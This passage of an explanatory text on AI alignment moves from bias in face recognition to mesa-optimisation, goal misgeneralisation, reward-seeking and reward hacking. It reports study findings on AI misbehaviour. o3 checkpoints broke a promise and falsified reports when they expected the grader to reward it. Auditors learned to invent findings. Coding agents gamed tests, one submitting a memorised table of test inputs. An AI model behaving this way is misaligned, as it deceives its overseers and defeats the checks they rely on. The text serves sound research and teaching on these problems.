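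Results that Grother presented in June 2026 show how large these differences can still be. An Innovatrics algorithm used a threshold that gives about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Ghana about once in 1,550, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. It falsely matched a man born in Poland with one born in Ghana at most about once in a million comparisons.

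A skin-colour detector would not produce this pattern. It would confuse two Polish men as readily as two Ghanaian men, and it would have no reason to confuse Vietnamese men at almost the same rate as Ghanaian men. The pattern fits a shortage of training examples better, but NIST tests algorithms as black boxes, so its results cannot confirm which photographs the developers used.

### British police systems

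The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested several police systems on the same 401 volunteers. It mixes their photographs with about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. With no minimum similarity score set, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

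The differences appeared when the testers set a threshold. The middle column below covers searches for people who were not in the database, and the last column covers searches for people who were.

| Group | False match at threshold 0.8 | Right person found at threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
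| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The rate of false matches was about 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men, which skin colour alone cannot explain. The ratio is uncertain because the figures come from only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

The threshold matters as much as the algorithm. At 0.9, no group had false matches, while at 0.7 they occurred in 72% of searches for Black women and 8% of those for White men. A high threshold also produces fewer leads. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces complained that a more accurate version of the system returned fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version they knew was biased. The controllers had therefore chosen part of the disparity.

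The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) replies that trained staff check every result before anyone acts on it, and that the government has bought a new algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) found that the new algorithm made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. At a much stricter threshold, the algorithm found 97.4% of the matches for Asian volunteers, 95.2% for White volunteers and 92.5% for Black volunteers. The underlying scores still differ between groups, but the differences do not change the result when the photographs are good and the threshold is sensible. They might matter more with poor images from a security camera.

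Live recognition is harder, because people walk past the camera without posing. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the system on volunteers walking through crowds in central London. At a threshold that police have used, with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of those it should have and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 5,700. It recognised Black men most often (94%) and White men least often (86%), though chance could explain the difference. The recognition rate varied slightly more between locations and days, from 84% to 93%, and chance is unlikely to explain that variation.

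Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a second study of the force's system, by the University of Cambridge. That study also found that the system recognised Black men best, and in this study the difference was statistically significant. The force paused its use of the system and later resumed it. At the firm's door, the same pattern would lock out White men most often, the reverse of the skin-colour camera's behaviour. On a police watchlist, it makes a wanted Black man more likely to be caught than a wanted White man.

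### The tank detector that probably never existed

Taylor and colleagues retold the most famous example of a model learning the wrong thing, the story of a network that judged tanks by the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story through dozens of books, talks and articles back to 1992 and finds no original source. The versions disagree about whether the network separates American tanks from Soviet ones or looks for tanks hidden among trees, and about whether it relies on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed.

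The article suggests that the story began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question at a conference, about some early neural network research. The researchers had in fact chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem. A later writer similarly misreported a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The writer presented the flaw as an accident, but the network's makers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

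The article recommends using documented cases instead. The tank story can still illustrate how a shortcut works, but it isn't evidence that shortcuts are common or that engineers fail to notice them. Dietterich's bubbles and the surgeons' ink are better evidence that the problem is real, though a few cases can't show how often it happens.

The skin-colour camera is also hypothetical. Scimeca and colleagues nearly produced one in a controlled experiment, but none of the tests of commercial systems described here found a system that sorted people by skin colour alone.

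## Whether a trained model has an objective of its own

The skin-colour camera has a learned rule but no *learned goal*, an outcome that it pursues across different situations. If the lock on the office door jammed, the camera would keep scoring pictures and would not look for another way to let light-skinned people in. The usual definition of the alignment problem is about the objective that a system ends up optimising, so taken literally it applies only to systems that optimise for something.

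### Bottle caps and planners

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings for a low loss, and so is a route planner that compares journeys by how long they take. The paper uses a bottle cap to show that a system can have a purpose without pursuing an objective. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the optimising by searching for a shape that would work. Image classifiers, such as the one in the door camera, generally aren't optimisers either.

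But training might also produce a network that does a search of its own, because searching helps with the task. There would then be two optimisers. The paper calls the training algorithm the *base optimiser* and the loss or reward it optimises the *base objective*. It calls the network a *mesa-optimiser* (giving "mesa" as Greek for "below") and the objective its search uses the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

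Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes, and every door in the training mazes is red. Later it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

| | In the maze |
| --- | --- |
| What the programmers want | Reach a door |
| Base objective | 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise |
| Possible mesa-objective | 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise |
| Behaviour in the new maze | Goes to the red objects and passes the blue doors |

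An agent like this has outer alignment because the base objective matches what the programmers want, but it lacks inner alignment because its mesa-objective differs from the base objective. The paper calls it *pseudo-aligned* because the two objectives agree on the training mazes but not elsewhere. Inner alignment differs from what *Misaligned by Design* calls internal alignment, which requires only the best possible result on the loss function. The red-seeking agent could meet that requirement by scoring perfectly in training.

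An observer of the agent can see only its *behavioural objective*, the one it appears to optimise. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this is not useful. The paper defines the behavioural objective as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone fits many reward functions, which is a problem for that definition.

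The paper's best-known illustration of an inner mismatch is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people want other things, and some decide not to have children. The paper acknowledges that the analogy would break down if examined closely. The analogy still suggests that a selection process can produce something that plans and whose aims differ from what the process selected for, but it provides no evidence about how often gradient descent does so.

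### What a reward does to a model

Rewarding an agent for collecting coins does not by itself give it the objective of obtaining reward or collecting coins. In standard reinforcement learning, the network's input is what the agent observes, such as the pixels of a game. The training algorithm computes the reward separately and uses it to adjust the network's parameters, so that whatever calculations led to a well-rewarded action have more influence next time, even if those calculations do not refer to the reward.

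The researcher Alex Turner made this argument in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. One of its examples, repeated in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026), is an AI that grabs rubbish. Training might leave it with a computation like "if something near the centre of view looks like rubbish, run this grabbing routine". That computation can earn plenty of reward, but an engineer who inspected it would find a rubbish detector and a motor command, with no representation of reward.

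The argument shows only that training does not automatically make a model want reward. A language model's training data includes descriptions of how developers train language models, so the model may be able to predict which answers the program scoring it will rate highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that fitting answers to whatever the scorer rates highly brings high reward under almost any reward function. A model could therefore learn to do this, and experiments are needed to show whether a given model has.

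### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is an agent that ignored a moved coin in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

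The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast this goal misgeneralisation with a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or falling into a pit. It also differs from reward hacking, because the agent in the new levels scores badly even by the reward it was trained on.

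An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them, because the coin is often on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's lead of less than four points may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, a reader might take the 59.13% as evidence that the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

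The agent might have learned to head for the wall that the coin used to lie beside, rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached this wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time.

The training method uses an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two learned different stand-ins for the coin, even though they were trained in the same run with the same correct reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent went through the wall, so the critic associated the wall with reward, while the actor continued past it.

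The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Scimeca and colleagues found the same preference for colour over shape in image classifiers, but the agent's preference is harder to call a mistake, because reaching yellow things and reaching lines both fit the training mazes and only the researchers could say which goal they had meant.

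Another game shows an agent pursuing the means instead of the end. The agent needed keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

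### In what sense the agent has a goal

A sceptic could describe the CoinRun agent as a door camera with a longer rule: press right, and jump if something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues propose a test for when talk of goals is justified. Take the path τ that a system follows and compare two explanations of it. On the *agent* explanation, the system is trying to get reward under some reward function. On the *device* explanation, it has a fixed response to each situation and no aim. The system counts as having misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

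p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In one calculation for a small grid world, a system that went reliably to the goal's old location took a path that was millions of times more likely if the system was an agent than if it was a device. A system that had memorised one route and then got stuck elsewhere had only a 7% probability of being an agent rather than a device.

This test is a reasonable account of what "pursuing a goal" adds to "following a rule". The CoinRun agent reaches the same end by different moves in levels it has never seen, and the camera does nothing comparable. But the test is hard to apply beyond toy worlds, because it requires a prior probability for every possible goal and the calculation soon becomes too large. It also measures only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so CoinRun is not proof that a network was searching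 through plans to achieve a wrong internal objective.

The failure is also easy to prevent in this game. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A little variation shows which cue matters, as with the few exceptions in the door camera's photographs. How much variation is needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

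These results depended on the researchers knowing what to vary. They had placed the coin at the right-hand wall during training themselves, so they knew which two goals to distinguish.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

Nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers can test whether auditors could discover an unknown goal by planting one first. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model was trained on documents about what reward models prefer, and it generalised from these beliefs to acting on them.

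Developers now also use language models as auditors. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to question other models with hidden behaviours planted in their *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. In their first two attempts, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions it had not established, because its reward depended on finding something.

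They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and used models with nothing to find for half of the training targets. The resulting auditor, a version of Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model, very rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. But Rosu and Wang also report that the auditing systems developers use in practice largely fail against targets trained to resist them.

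Success at finding planted behaviour carries over only partly to ordinary models, where auditors have no known answer to check their findings against. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, there may be nothing to find, or the model may have learned a kind of goal that nobody thought to plant. Audits also find behaviours, such as flattering the user, and one behaviour can serve several goals, so finding it may not show which goal the model has.

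### Whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at the evaluation company Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested whether a model was trying to do what its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a model with this goal behaves identically to one that does what the developers want. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader.

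1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train the first copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite, double ones.
3. Train the second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks and count how often each uses single quotes.

The measure is the difference between the two rates:

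gap = rate(grader wants single, users want double) − rate(grader wants double, users want single)

If the first copy used single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert the rates to log-odds, so that they can still detect a change in a style the model almost always or almost never uses.

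The documents, roughly 4,600 for each preference, include blog posts, memos and news articles. They describe only what the grader or the users like. If they had described AI models using single quotes, a copy could simply have imitated those models. The researchers also kept the preference out of the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it thought the evaluators wanted.

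The swap sets two parties against each other, which avoids a problem that spoiled their earlier attempts. Models told about one party's taste assumed that the others shared it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of EU law, and adopted the style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. It failed for the version meant to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this version had learned its role badly and that the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but that would make a single positive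 gap hard to interpret. A change in the gap during training is better evidence.

They found such a change in OpenAI's o3. They tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe a finished product. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The balance among those three changed little, which suggests that the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

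A further test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
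| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had read any documents. But believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word nearly every time, even though it also believed that the company's leaders wanted the task done. So the model could keep a promise, and whether it did depended largely on who it thought would score it. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

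This comes closer than CoinRun to showing that a model has a goal, because the researchers changed one of the model's beliefs and its behaviour changed as a result. It still does not show whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. They also treat what they call *reward-seeking* as a property of a model on a certain kind of task. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but never in ordinary conversation, in which case there would be no single answer to what its objective is.

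Researchers still disagree about how widespread the tendency is. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, warns against confusing this with reward hacking. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, behaves well as long as it expects someone competent to check its work. It may notice that it could cheat on a coding test, but do the work honestly because it expects a grader to catch it.

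*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This single null result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce a reward-seeker, but it does not overturn the o3 findings, since the models and their training differ. There are also signs of reward-seeking outside OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

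### Why a habit spreads in training

If o3 came to follow its grader more during training, something in the training must have favoured that tendency. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that cause this. Apollo Research argues that people have mostly debated these pressures in words until now, which makes their arguments hard to compare or test.

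The basic idea comes from population genetics, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model called Beam, contains a simple version of it. Let π be the share of a model's answers that show some trait, such as checking what the grader wants. Let g be how much more reward those answers earn than the others. The log-odds of the trait, L = ln(π / (1 − π)), then change at a rate of about

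dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The trait spreads if it brings more reward, but how fast depends on how common it already is. With the same advantage, the log-odds of a trait found in half of all answers grow about 25 times as fast as those of a trait found in 1%. Going from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of the time needed to go from 1% to 50%. A trait that never appears cannot spread at all, because training has nothing to reinforce.

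A slow start like this could make a tendency look absent in early tests and common later. It also means developers can learn something from a model before reinforcement learning begins. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour before this training predicted its behaviour afterwards, though the prevalence of a behaviour could change dramatically in between. Adding the behaviour's reward advantage improved the prediction. They used a related equation to predict gains in the reward itself. After they fitted its constant on a single run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs.

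*Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking in a toy model. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model is trained on a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them is reinforced by a hundredth of the training, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by all of it. In the toy model, the habit can start out much rarer than such tricks and still overtake them if the training is varied enough.

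This is a problem because variety in training fixed the CoinRun agent. Scattering the coins distinguished an agent that goes right from one that seeks the coin, but no arrangement of coins can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about expanding the training data. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader scores as well as a model that does what its developers want, so training cannot penalise it.

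### Misaligned or merely inaccurate

The door camera has no goal, so it can't have the wrong one. It still makes mistakes, but so does a camera with a dirty lens, which nobody would call misaligned. Whether the skin-colour camera counts as misaligned depends on the definition.

Paul Christiano's *intent alignment* requires a system to try to do what its operator wants. A guard who tries to admit only staff but mixes up two faces is aligned, while one who recognises everyone but lets in friends after hours is misaligned. The definition hardly applies to the camera, which isn't trying to do anything. It fits the late o3 checkpoint much better, since that model could have kept its promise but broke it when it expected a better score.

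Separating motive from skill in this way is useful because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an agent that fails through incompetence can cause accidents, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results. If the door jams, the camera does nothing about it, but an agent that wanted light-skinned people inside might find another entrance. The drawback of the definition is that it counts a misunderstanding of what people want as a lack of skill. Critics reply that a powerful system with good intentions and a poor grasp of human values could also do great damage, and that calling this a problem of competence makes it sound less urgent than it is.

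OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early model for writing code, calls a model misaligned if it could do what the user wants but does not. This test does not mention trying. Two of the cameras from the two-weight model illustrate it. One used skin colour alone, while the other used the mixture that gradient descent finds, with a weight of 1.8 on colour and 0.6 on face structure. They make the same decision about every visitor. If a filter over the lens removes the colour signal, the mixture camera gives every employee a score of +0.6 and every stranger −0.6, so it still classifies everyone correctly, while the colour-only camera gives everyone a score of zero.

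By this test, the mixture camera is misaligned, because it can tell staff from strangers but skin colour overrides what it has learned. The colour-only camera is merely incapable. The distinction is strange, since both cameras lock out the same engineer, but it is useful for repairs, because the first needs a filter and the second needs retraining. The test's weak point is the word "could", because if ten more photographs would teach the colour-only camera to use faces, someone might say that it could do so already.

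If any unintended behaviour counts as misalignment, both cameras are misaligned, and so is the one with the dirty lens. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected in 2020 that a definition covering every bad outcome would count all technology as unsafe. It doesn't help to call failed brakes or a collapsed bridge misaligned.

Defenders of a broad definition can answer by distinguishing failures by their cause. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the problem as a gap between the true objective and the training proxy. The skin-colour camera has such a gap, which a dirty lens would not create. It is reasonable to call the camera misaligned, as long as nobody concludes that it wants anything.

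Some real systems fall between inaccuracy and misalignment. The algorithm that confused Ghanaian men with one another in NIST's tests was apparently measuring the right thing, faces, but badly for some people, which looks like inaccuracy. If the cause was a training set with too few African faces, however, the developers had optimised for a different population from the one they meant to serve, and by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's account that is misalignment too.

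## When more optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a camera unlocks a door when it recognises a face, but wrongly opens for one random picture in a thousand. A stranger who holds up one picture has a 0.1% chance of getting in. If the stranger can search for the camera's mistakes by trying 10,000 different pictures, about ten of them will fool it, so the stranger is almost certain to get in even though the camera is just as accurate as before.

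Training is a search for high scores. A proxy may match what the controller wants in nearly every ordinary case, but a strong enough search can find the rare cases where the score is high and the result is bad. This is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

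*Reward hacking* is the same thing in an AI system. The system scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the purpose. In another of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an automated search was supposed to evolve a circuit with its own oscillator, but it produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers.

### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions, optimising an objective that leaves anything out eventually does unlimited harm. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't increase everything at once. It changes the world in whatever way moves the proxy towards its maximum.

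Suppose the door system has 10 units of computing effort for each visitor. It uses x units to open quickly and y units to check who the visitor is, so x + y = 10. The result is worth ln x + ln y to the firm, so doubling either x or y always adds the same value. The proxy measures only how quickly the door opens.

| Speed (x) | Checks (y) | Proxy | Worth to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
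| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.6 |

At the start, the firm gains four times as much as it loses from a small shift from checks to speed. An installer who watched only this stage would conclude that the proxy worked. Once the firm has 8 units on speed and 2 on checks, the same shift loses four times what it gains. As the amount spent on checks, y, approaches zero, the loss grows without limit while the proxy keeps rising.

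The theorem covers every continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it includes and omits at least one other. It has two main conditions. The first is that, for any level of the person's utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a *compact* set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually reduces the person's utility below any given level.

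The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those the person would accept. From there, the robot can still raise the score by slightly lowering an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to raise one it includes. The highest scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, so a robot that gets close enough to the maximum has to leave them.

Both conditions matter in the door example. If a law required at least 5 units of checking, the second condition would fail, and maximising speed would stop at the best possible split. If the worth were 2x + y, the first condition would fail, because every shift towards speed would increase the worth. But diminishing returns are common, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a form of them is enough to satisfy the first condition.

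"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its theorem with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but only the first is easy to measure. Whichever two the proxy included, total utility eventually fell below its starting point. The result applies to a fixed proxy, so it doesn't rule out success for designers who monitor the results and revise the proxy in time.

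### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy could be safe however hard a system optimises it. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite ways:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is the average total reward that a policy earns. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse, and the proxy is called *unhackable*.

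Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom seems safe. It ranks the attic above the kitchen, but the owner values them equally, so this ranking doesn't reverse the owner's preference.

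The second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with 60% probability and does nothing else. It earns 0.6 by both the proxy and the owner's standard. Another policy cleans the attic with 50% probability and always cleans the kitchen, so it earns 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 by the owner's standard. The first policy scores higher by the proxy but is much worse by the owner's standard.

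Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same reward. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two non-constant sums of this kind rank policies differently, some small change to a policy will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds among policies that already do well on the proxy, because small changes in every direction are still available. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

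Skalse and colleagues say this standard is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot that somehow solved climate change would do badly on its proxy but very well by human standards. That counts as a reversal, but it isn't a cause for concern. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead count a reward function as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, on this account, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the existing policy. By this standard, the door system could go from 2 units of speed to 7 without hacking, even though it passes the best split on the way.

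### Choosing the best of n answers

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before the true result gets worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answer in a pair this "gold" model would choose. They then used a smaller model to select answers and scored those answers with the gold model.

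In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy keeps the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the stronger the optimisation. The researchers measured how far selection moves the answers from the original model's usual output with the *KL divergence*, which is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as the chosen answers become less typical. For best-of-n,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

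If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average true reward follows

true reward = d(a − bd)

The constant a sets the initial gain, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The calculation below uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
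| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 2.5 (peak) |
| 10 | About 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

Nobody could sample 200 billion answers to a question, so these values make the proxy look safer than the real proxies were. Gao and colleagues found the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2, and it predicted the new results well. A similar formula, d(a − b ln d), fitted reinforcement learning better. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same gain, so values of d are not comparable between the two methods.

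Random errors in the proxy cannot explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and noise, which follow bell curves of equal width. Optimisation then raises the true reward by half as much as the proxy reward, so more of it never does harm. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then keeps selecting longer answers beyond the point where extra length makes them better. Gao and colleagues think b comes mostly from errors of this kind. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and more training data also helped.

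These results are from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work found the same pattern. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them well.

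Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more optimisation a larger set of comparisons can support. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41% and double the KL divergence at which to stop. The choices again came from a model rather than people, so the rule still needs to be tested on human choices.

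The evidence for very capable systems is theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. It assumes that few of the outcomes the agent could bring about are good, and that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of another. To make such an agent safe, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. The danger in this model comes from the agent's competence, which an untrained robot that just falls over does not have.

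In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent maintains the software of a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. They also prove that limited optimisation can beat doing nothing useful, even with very little information about what people want. The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is the weakest part of the argument, because people usually value similar outcomes similarly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, but leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

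### Answers that convince without being correct

In these simulations, the gold model is right by definition. Real people make mistakes, so a system can also exploit the difference between what they approve of and what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves this out, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to move between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

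Something similar happened with the language models in the International AI Safety Report's example, which became more convincing without being right more often. This can look like progress. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If training makes the wrong answers persuasive enough to win approval 70% of the time, the overall rate rises to 80%, although the model is still wrong half the time. To notice the problem, the developers need some questions whose answers they already know.

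### Coding agents that game their tests

Computer programs are easier to check, because a developer can run automated tests on them. But passing the tests is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. An agent that can run code and use the internet has many ways to pass without solving the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. A second, hidden set tested the features in combination, as a real user would use them. A program that met the specification would pass both. All the leading agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler.

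A gap like this does not prove cheating, since a program written without cheating can have a bug that only the hidden tests reveal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore uses a monitor that examines each solution. It counts confirmed cheating only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear never to cheat.

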